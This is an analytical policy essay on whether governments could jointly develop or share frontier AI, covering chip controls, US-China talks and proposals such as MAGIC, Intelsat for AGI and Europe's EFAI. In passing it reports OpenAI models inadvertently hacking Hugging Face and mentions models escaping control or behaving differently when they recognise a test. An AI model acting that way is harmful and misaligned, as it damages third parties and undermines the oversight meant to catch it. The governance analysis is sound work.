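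Sharing a frontier model's weights could be expensive for governments. Suppose a company spends 100 on developing a model and expects revenue of 150 if it keeps the weights to itself, but only 110 if foreign partners also get them and compete with it. Sharing would cut its profit from 50 to 10, so governments would have to pay it at least 40 to get it to agree. CERN's members did not have to compensate companies in this way, because no company was selling particle collisions.

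A government could also compel companies to cooperate. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets an American president control the distribution of scarce goods and services and require companies to accept defence contracts. Read literally, the Act might allow the president to bring frontier development into a single government project, but it is uncertain whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

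So far the US government has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

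The Pentagon's relations with Anthropic were much worse. Anthropic sought assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, however, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

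A government that designates an American developer a supply-chain risk would probably be even warier of a foreign co-owner. Any joint project would need consent from the company, which holds the weights, and from the government, which controls exports and can damage the company's business. The December announcement shows that Anthropic and the government could still cooperate when both saw a danger.

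A joint AI project could include companies under rules like ITER's, which let a manufacturer sell a finished part and keep its trade secrets. An AI company could sell the project access to its model without handing over the weights, although the member governments would then be customers more than partners.

### Chips and talks with China

The United States is also withholding hardware from China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed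 chips were still not reaching China in September.

On 16 November the Commerce Department went further and restricted chips for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Renting is normally the easiest kind of sharing to supervise and revoke, but Washington can't easily supervise a data centre in another country. Earlier restrictions on Chinese supercomputers disrupted particular machines without stopping the wider programme, and the new rules could have a similar effect. But AI may be more vulnerable because its developers need very large numbers of advanced chips.

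The two governments were talking about AI throughout this period.

| Meeting in 2026 | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing signed |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions, with chip disputes unresolved |

The September agreement left unclear which incidents would qualify and what the governments would tell each other, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, EconoTimes'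 *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported.

In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders held hands and briefly hugged, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Bessent said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The two countries' 2024 agreement had covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

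The United States and China meet some of the historical conditions for sharing but not others. Rivals have started joint facilities only when their relations were improving, and relations between these two were improving in late 2026, at least in tone. Governments have also pooled dangerous know-how only with partners of similar ability. China comes closer than most American allies to matching American AI models, though not American chips. But in 1993 the United States wanted Russia's experience of long spaceflights and worried about Russian weakness, whereas it has no comparable need for Chinese AI and worries about Chinese strength. So far the talks have produced parallel promises and a way to exchange warnings, neither of which requires a shared machine.

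### Reasons to share anyway

A model that escapes its developer's control could harm every country, including the one that built it. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. A similar accident could easily cross a border, so each government has some interest in its rival's ability to control its models. The United States had the same kind of interest when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

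Whether this outweighs rivalry depends on what else the shared knowledge can be used for. Suppose a method for keeping models under control would benefit the rival by 8 and the sharing state by 5, because fewer accidents would reach it. In Grieco's formula, with k = 1, sharing is worth 5 − (8 − 5) = 2, so the state shares. If the method also lets the rival deploy stronger models sooner, the rival's gain might rise to 12. Sharing is then worth 5 − (12 − 5) = −2, so the state withholds the method. The case for sharing safety research with a rival is therefore strongest for methods that make models safer without making them more useful.

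The United States also depends on its partners to make chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The most advanced lithography machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. The United States withheld rocket technology from India because it could influence the supplier, but it needs the cooperation of several governments to withhold chips from China.

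Those governments could ask for a share in frontier AI in return, much as other countries could offer Intelsat ground stations. This is the best argument for a joint project among allies, because it gives the United States a reason to include them even though it doesn't need their money. But the allies also depend on the United States. Europe's fastest public supercomputer uses Nvidia processors, and American firms design most of the leading AI chips. No group of allies could easily build a frontier laboratory if Washington refused to supply it.

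The spread of open models may also make secrecy seem pointless, as it seemed in 1958 when governments opened magnetic fusion research. Anthropic and OpenAI stressed in December that American laboratories were not the only ones doing AI research. But nobody had a working fusion reactor to protect in 1958, whereas AI companies already have working products, and even a lead of a few months can be worth a great deal to them.

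### Different precedents for different layers

AI consists of several layers that governments could share or withhold separately, and each has a different closest precedent.

| Layer | Closest historical case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Urenco's centrifuges | Separate companies make them, without a common treaty |
| Computing centres | Europe's shared civilian supercomputers | One training run can occupy a whole centre for months |
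| Weights of the strongest models | Programs that simulate warheads | Companies sell access to the models |
| Safety research | Magnetic fusion after 1958 | Some results help attackers |

Chips resemble centrifuges because a few friendly countries can make them and want to keep the equipment from rivals. Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium in an appendix. History suggests that countries with their own part of the technology will coordinate export rules, while other allies will get finished chips. But chips have far more civilian customers than centrifuges do, so controls on them disrupt more ordinary trade.

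Governments can share a computing centre as easily as they share JUPITER if its users are researchers who each need it for a few days. Like a weapons laboratory, a frontier developer with enough work to fill the centre would save little by sharing it.

The weights of frontier models are the hardest layer to share. Like warhead design software, they contain valuable knowledge in a form that is easy to copy, and the United States exchanges warhead design information with only one close ally. Stolen weights would also be easier to use than stolen warhead software, because they run on any suitable computers, while the software is of limited use without test records and experienced designers. Developers do often publish the weights of older or weaker models.

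Safety research is the easiest part of frontier AI to share because governments can exchange results while each keeps its own models, just as they exchanged fusion results while keeping their own machines. They would probably still have to withhold some of it, as they did with fusion research. A method for detecting deception in a model could be open to everyone, but testing whether a model can break widely used cryptography may produce a working attack.

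## What the record predicts for each proposal

Proposals for joint AI development usually combine several of these layers in one organization. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of institution that governments could set up. A commission would identify where scientists agree about advanced AI, and a governance organization would set standards and help countries meet them. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop or acquire powerful models and give its members access. An "AI Safety Project" would give safety researchers leading models to study and large computers to use.

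The main proposals range from a single developer for the whole world to exchanges of safety research. Only the collaborative project and the safety project would pool facilities as CERN does.

| Proposal | What members would pool | Who would join | Who would govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | All advanced AI development | As many states as possible | Member states |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Frontier development by contracted companies | The United States, eight allies and later others | Members, with 52 per cent of votes for the United States |
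| Allied partnership | Frontier training runs | The United States and its allies | Governments and companies, under American leadership |
| Open Global Investment | Money and profits | Anyone who may buy shares | Company boards, under the host government's rules |
| European Future AI Initiative | Public computing time and private money | Seven EU states, the European Commission and private partners | A non-profit laboratory with an advisory committee |
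| Joint safety research | Methods and results | Allies and rivals | Each government separately, by agreement |

### One developer for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. Member states would fund the consortium together, keep it highly secure and share the benefits fairly. They would also ban advanced AI development everywhere else, although companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks.

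The proposal does not address whether governments would accept such a ban. The Baruch Plan included a similar ban and failed, and no government in the historical cases gave up an existing weapons programme to join a shared facility. Under MAGIC, the United States and China would both have to stop training models that their companies sell and their armed forces expect to use, and on this record neither will agree to that.

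Supporters could reply that uncontrolled AI endangers its owner in a way that a bomb does not. The earlier formula for joining a risky agreement can take account of this. Joining was worth pG − (1 − p)L, where p is the chance that the members complete the agreement, G is its value to the state and L is the cost of a collapse. Suppose that unrestrained competition has a probability q of causing a catastrophe that costs the state D, and that a completed agreement removes this danger. The state should then join if

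pG − (1 − p)L + pqD > 0

With p = 0.5, G = 10 and L = 30, the first two terms come to −10, so the state joins only if qD is more than 20. If the harm from a catastrophe, D, is 100, the state must put the chance of one, q, above 20 per cent. A government that puts it at 5 per cent should therefore refuse, and one that puts it at 30 per cent should accept. Both governments could be willing to join if they became much more frightened of a catastrophe and each believed that the other was frightened too.

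The prediction would be wrong if the United States and China both ratified a treaty that reserved the most capable models for one international laboratory, then stopped their own training above the agreed limit. A temporary pause by both countries would not refute it, because each would keep its staff, computers and existing models.

A United Nations project would have similar difficulties. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) rates it as more legitimate than a coalition of democracies and more likely to include China. But it would be less feasible, require more concessions to authoritarian governments and be vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

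### A coalition with an American majority

"Intelsat for AGI", a proposal by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, draws on their study of Intelsat as a model for governing AGI. It would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because advanced chips depend on their companies. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later.

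The project would hire one or more companies to develop AI and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries that stopped such training would get cheap but restricted access to the models, a small share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

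Votes would follow equity, as they did in Intelsat.

| Shareholder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founding members | 15% in total |
| All countries in good standing | 10% in total |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% in total |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights or setting its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders have 67 per cent of the equity, just enough to meet the voting requirement without anyone else. Any four founders could block a major decision, because six of the nine must agree.

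The need for founders' consent may constrain the United States more than the voting requirement does. Only countries could vote, so shares that companies bought might carry no votes. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent, and the rules counted only the remaining 77, the American share of the votes would rise to 52/77, or 67.5 per cent. The United States could then reach two-thirds alone, but it would still need the consent of five other founders.

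Forethought also wants physical protection against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could switch the computers off. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the models' weights and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody could use the weights unless six of the nine founders agreed.

Splitting the key would also make theft much harder. If each founder had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing its part in a given year, the chance that a thief collected six or more parts would be about one in a million. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Unless its chips can hide them from the machines' operators, a host government could copy the model while it was running, and a switch in London or Tokyo could stop only the original.

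The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and first claim on advanced chips by joining. The other founders could also press it to join by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China or build their own system. But these allies also depend on the United States, which weakens their threats.

Money is a weak motive now but could become a stronger one. Based on recent trends, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, two and a half times what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested in 2025. If costs rise that far, the United States may need partners. A shortage of electricity or chips could create that need sooner.

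The allies would give up more than Intelsat's European members did. Those members could develop their own satellites while they waited for permanent terms. The AI coalition would also replace its temporary rules, no later than 2045 or five years after it developed AGI, but its members would have promised not to train frontier models independently. They might therefore have less bargaining power in the second negotiation than in the first. Their main protection would be their parts of the encryption key and their control of chipmaking equipment.

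On this record, the United States won't sign such a treaty while its companies can still raise the money and obtain the chips without it. If it signs one later, it will probably offer its partners revenue, guaranteed access and some votes, as it did in Intelsat, but keep control of the model weights. The first prediction would be wrong if the United States signed while its companies had no serious shortage of money or chips, and the second would be wrong if it let other governments switch off or lock its most capable models.

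Forethought thinks the project is more likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. They would then see much more to gain and might take even extreme foreign threats seriously. But Forethought acknowledges that leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet. It also warns that a government-led project might be slow, badly run or too powerful.

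An allied partnership would be a looser version of the same idea. In *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2025) suggested that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs as a joint megaproject with companies. Belfield thought this could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than development by large companies or individual states.

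The allies would probably agree on who may buy chips long before they trained a model together. Urenco's three partners coordinated exports of a technology they all possessed, but no group of allies outside the United States has frontier AI to the same degree. The United States and its partners already restrict some chip exports. This prediction would look weaker if an allied government took part in a joint frontier training run before the allies had common export rules.

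### Foreign shareholders

Governments could also share ownership of AI companies without a joint laboratory. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares widely to foreign investors. The host government would set rules for responsible development, and investors would get some protection against expropriation. Bostrom called the model very imperfect but thought it more practical than projects like CERN, Intelsat or the Manhattan Project, especially if AGI is close.

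Shareholding can narrow the gap in gains between rivals. Suppose an American company earns a profit of 100, and a rival state gives the gap the same weight as its own gain (k = 1 in Grieco's formula). If the rival owns nothing, it values the company's success at 0 − (100 − 0) = −100. If it owns 40 per cent, it values the same success at 40 − (60 − 40) = 20.

If the company's models also have military value for the United States worth another 50, America's gain rises to 110 and the rival's valuation falls to 40 − (110 − 40) = −30. Dividends can't fully compensate a state for a weapon that someone else controls. The rival might also doubt that it would receive them, because the host government could block payments or take over the company.

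Eurodif, the enrichment company that let foreign governments buy shares without learning the technology, shows the danger of owning part of a plant without controlling its output. Iran was an investor but received no enriched uranium from its stake after the 1979 revolution, and it argued with France over the money until 1991. Both governments had other reasons for the dispute, including hostages and Iran's war with Iraq.

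Wide foreign shareholding is the easiest of these proposals to carry out, because it requires no new laboratory and companies want the capital. Some will happen without any policy if OpenAI and Anthropic complete their share offerings. Based on this record, foreigners will receive money and perhaps votes at shareholders' meetings, but the host government will deny them access to model weights and training methods and limit purchases by rival states.

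The prediction would be wrong if the United States let a foreign state's board representative see a company's most sensitive technical information. A binding treaty against expropriation would be less surprising, since governments already sign investment treaties. A harder test would be whether the United States honoured the treaty for a Chinese investor during a crisis.

### Europe's "CERN for AI"

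European leaders have used CERN's name for several different projects. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, described a planned partnership to build large AI computing centres as "akin to a CERN for AI", according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris Action Summit*. In July 2026 the EU offered companies €10 billion towards seven of these centres, called gigafactories, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips.

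Another project, RAISE, has €107 million and operates as a distributed network (CADE, *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*). In February 2026 the Commission launched a competition to fund a single project to train a frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The winner would have to develop a model with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

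These plans fall short of CERN, whose members jointly pay for and govern its accelerators. A gigafactory belongs to the companies that win the contract, a research network has no central machine, and a competition gives the money to one team. The plans could still be good policy, because Europe may need computing capacity more than it needs another international organization.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants something closer to CERN. Its *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution that would give leading researchers large resources and considerable freedom to develop trustworthy AI. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* adds that Canadian, Swiss and British partners could contribute money, computers and talent. It recommends a board with both technical and political members, and it advises against deciding by consensus because that has slowed earlier European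 projects.

CERN's two-thirds rule for approving programmes gives some support to this advice, but CERN also lets members opt out of particular programmes. An AI laboratory that spent most of its budget on one large training run could not easily let members opt out, so an outvoted government might have to pay anyway or leave.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. EFAI will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a laboratory (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reported initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have committed €800 million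 over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

The laboratory will be open and non-profit. According to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, it will study new designs for AI, such as models of the physical world, and receive 100 million GPU hours a year (GPUs are the chips most AI developers use). EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS (Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026)).

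One hundred million GPU hours would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year, roughly a ninth of the chips in a planned gigafactory. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, the annual total would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. This could be enough for one very large training run, but it would leave nothing for the many smaller experiments that researchers need to decide what to train.

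Money is more of a limit. The private commitment is €160 million a year, and the four large American companies together invested that much about every four hours in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the gap because EFAI gets its computing time separately. But CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model that cost €100 million in EFAI's first year would cost about €15 billion in its fifth. EFAI would need either much more money or a cheaper method, and its interest in new designs suggests that its founders are looking for a cheaper method.

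EFAI therefore seems to pool the research that precedes frontier development more than frontier development itself. Some reports do not make this distinction clear. Telecompaper describes work on frontier models, while Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes a public-private collaboration to foster new European startups. Both descriptions could be right if researchers test promising methods at the laboratory and companies then turn them into products.

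EFAI's apparent forerunner had a similar division of labour. CFG described a European Frontier AI Initiative that France, Germany and the Commission intended to launch in early 2026. The initiative would have handed successful projects to private investors once they were ready. Its early research priorities included physical AI, world models, AI agents and reinforcement learning, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. If EFAI is the same project under a new name, it gained five member states and started most of a year late.

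Governments can share this kind of work fairly easily. Members don't have to give up military programmes, researchers can use the computers without leaving their own countries, and companies can keep their products. CERN's founders chose accelerators for similar reasons, but accelerator physics had no customers, whereas a successful AI design could be valuable within months.

Openness will also give other countries less reason to pay. An eighth government can read EFAI's papers, and companies in California or Shenzhen can use its methods with much larger computers. Members will need benefits that readers don't get, such as computing time, experienced staff and early contact with new companies. Loupia's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (2026) reported that Canadian researchers and startups had gained access to JUPITER and other EU-funded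 supercomputers. European governments evidently think they can trade access to computers with a friendly outsider.

Some discoveries may be too dangerous to publish. CFG recommended that the earlier initiative handle security-sensitive and dual-use research in-house, and warned about espionage. An open laboratory could not easily handle such research in-house. If EFAI discovers something that greatly helps hackers, its members will probably split the work into open and secret parts, as governments did with fusion, or send the sensitive part to national agencies.

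The United States could also affect EFAI, because Europe still depends on American chips. Von der Leyen said at the summit where EFAI began that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. In the historical cases, dependent countries didn't complete a shared strategic facility when the leading power firmly opposed it. But the United States has little reason to object to a modest open laboratory that buys American chips.

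On this record, EFAI will probably survive its first five years and produce research that others use, but its members won't jointly own a frontier model. This prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2031, the members withdrew enough money or computing time to close the laboratory, or if EFAI trained a model as capable as the best American ones and its governments shared control of the weights. If a private European company used EFAI's research to build such a model, the laboratory would be a success, but the governments would still not have pooled frontier development.

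### Safety research between rivals

Rivals could cooperate on AI without a joint laboratory by sharing research that makes AI safer. Bucknall and colleagues considered whether cooperation in four areas of this research could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | Example | Possible danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a rival has used for training | The checking tools could reveal how a data centre works |
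| Shared protocols | Common steps for testing a model or reporting an accident | Officials could reveal weaknesses in current practice |
| Infrastructure | A common system for identifying AI agents | A partner could hide a flaw in the software |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon | The test could reveal dangerous knowledge or a model's abilities |

They concluded that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. Work on verification does little to make a model more capable, and its purpose is to let someone check a claim while seeing as little else as possible. Rivals also have a reason to develop it together, because a government is more likely to trust a measuring device if its own engineers helped design it and know what it can't record.

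Protocols are even easier to separate from the models. A government can agree to test a model before release, isolate it after an accident and call a particular office without showing anyone the weights. The other side learns something about the government's procedures but gains almost no ability to build AI. The closest precedent is the American decision to share permissive action links with the Soviet Union.

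Evaluations are harder to share because a convincing test of a dangerous ability may require experts to write down how to carry out an attack. A rival could also learn from a good score how far ahead the tested model is. The two governments could still exchange general methods, such as ways to detect whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. A hidden flaw in shared infrastructure could also do damage for years, because both sides would keep using it.

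Joint verification is also risky, because a foreign engineer inspecting a device that measures computing activity may need to see the chips or the building around them. Rivals can reduce this risk by developing the device on neutral ground and testing it on ordinary computers. Installing it in a working data centre would be a more serious decision.

Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project that would go further by bringing researchers together and giving them advanced models. They recognized that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that develop those models. The companies would also have to let outsiders study valuable systems. Allies might manage this by having researchers visit the developer, as foreign astronomers do at the National Ignition Facility.

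If relations between the United States and China stay as they were in late 2026, the two countries will therefore probably exchange protocols and some verification research, but not build a joint safety laboratory with access to each other's best models. This prediction would be at least partly wrong if they built such a laboratory, or if their new AI dialogue had not produced a single shared testing procedure, accident protocol or verification method by the end of 2028. A lack of shared work could be weaker evidence against the prediction if relations had sharply deteriorated, because the prediction assumes that the two countries keep talking.

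### Inspectors before a laboratory

A joint developer with an exclusive right to build frontier AI would need inspectors, because otherwise a member could pay its share and secretly train a stronger model at home. This is an argument for negotiating a treaty and creating an inspectorate before building a joint laboratory. The laboratory's monopoly would be dependable only if governments could verify a limit on training, and a verified limit may provide much of the safety they want without the laboratory.

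Belfield's proposal includes institutions that could do this work. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules for frontier AI, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear material. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. Countries would therefore gain access to chips by accepting inspections, without having to hand their models to anyone.

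Suppose a treaty forbids frontier training and a state secretly uses 1 per cent of its declared chips for it. If inspectors check n randomly chosen records of chip use, the chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 300 checks, this is about 95 per cent. They wouldn't need to read every program, but they would need records that the state couldn't falsify and a complete list of its chips. Chips in a hidden data centre would not be in the sample.

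Nuclear history offers some support for starting with inspections. The IAEA began work in 1957 and governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, although they never created the international owner of nuclear industry that the Baruch Plan had proposed. But an AI treaty that exempted the existing powers, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, might not limit American and Chinese military models, which could be among the most dangerous.

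Supporters of a joint developer can borrow the Acheson-Lilienthal report's argument that inspectors who do no research may not recognize a new method. Inspectors of AI development could similarly fail to recognize a way to train models with far fewer chips. A joint laboratory at the frontier would be more likely to discover such a method itself and warn the inspectors.

A limit on training would also leave companies competing to reach it and looking for ways around it. Forethought wants a monopoly partly so that the developer can slow down or pause at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. Joint ownership could reward countries for complying, whereas inspections mostly burden them. Governments might also take years to negotiate an inspectorate, and by then the models they wanted to limit could already exist.

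These are good reasons to want a joint developer, but they don't explain why rivals would trust one before they could check what its members did at home. Inspection is also difficult, because AI has many civilian uses that outsiders can't easily tell from military ones. Vaynman and Volpe's framework puts such technologies among those with the worst prospects for arms control. Inspectors could count chips, as they do uranium, but the count wouldn't show what a finished model is for.

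Whether a project needs inspectors depends on what its members promise to give up. CERN, ITER and the space station didn't need an inspectorate to check for rival machines, because members could build whatever they liked elsewhere. EFAI and joint safety research can begin on the same terms. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI can't, because both would ban frontier training outside the project. Rival states, at least, will probably create an exclusive developer only after an inspectorate is working, if at all. This prediction would be wrong if the United States and China gave a joint laboratory sole rights to frontier AI before their inspectors had entered each other's data centres.
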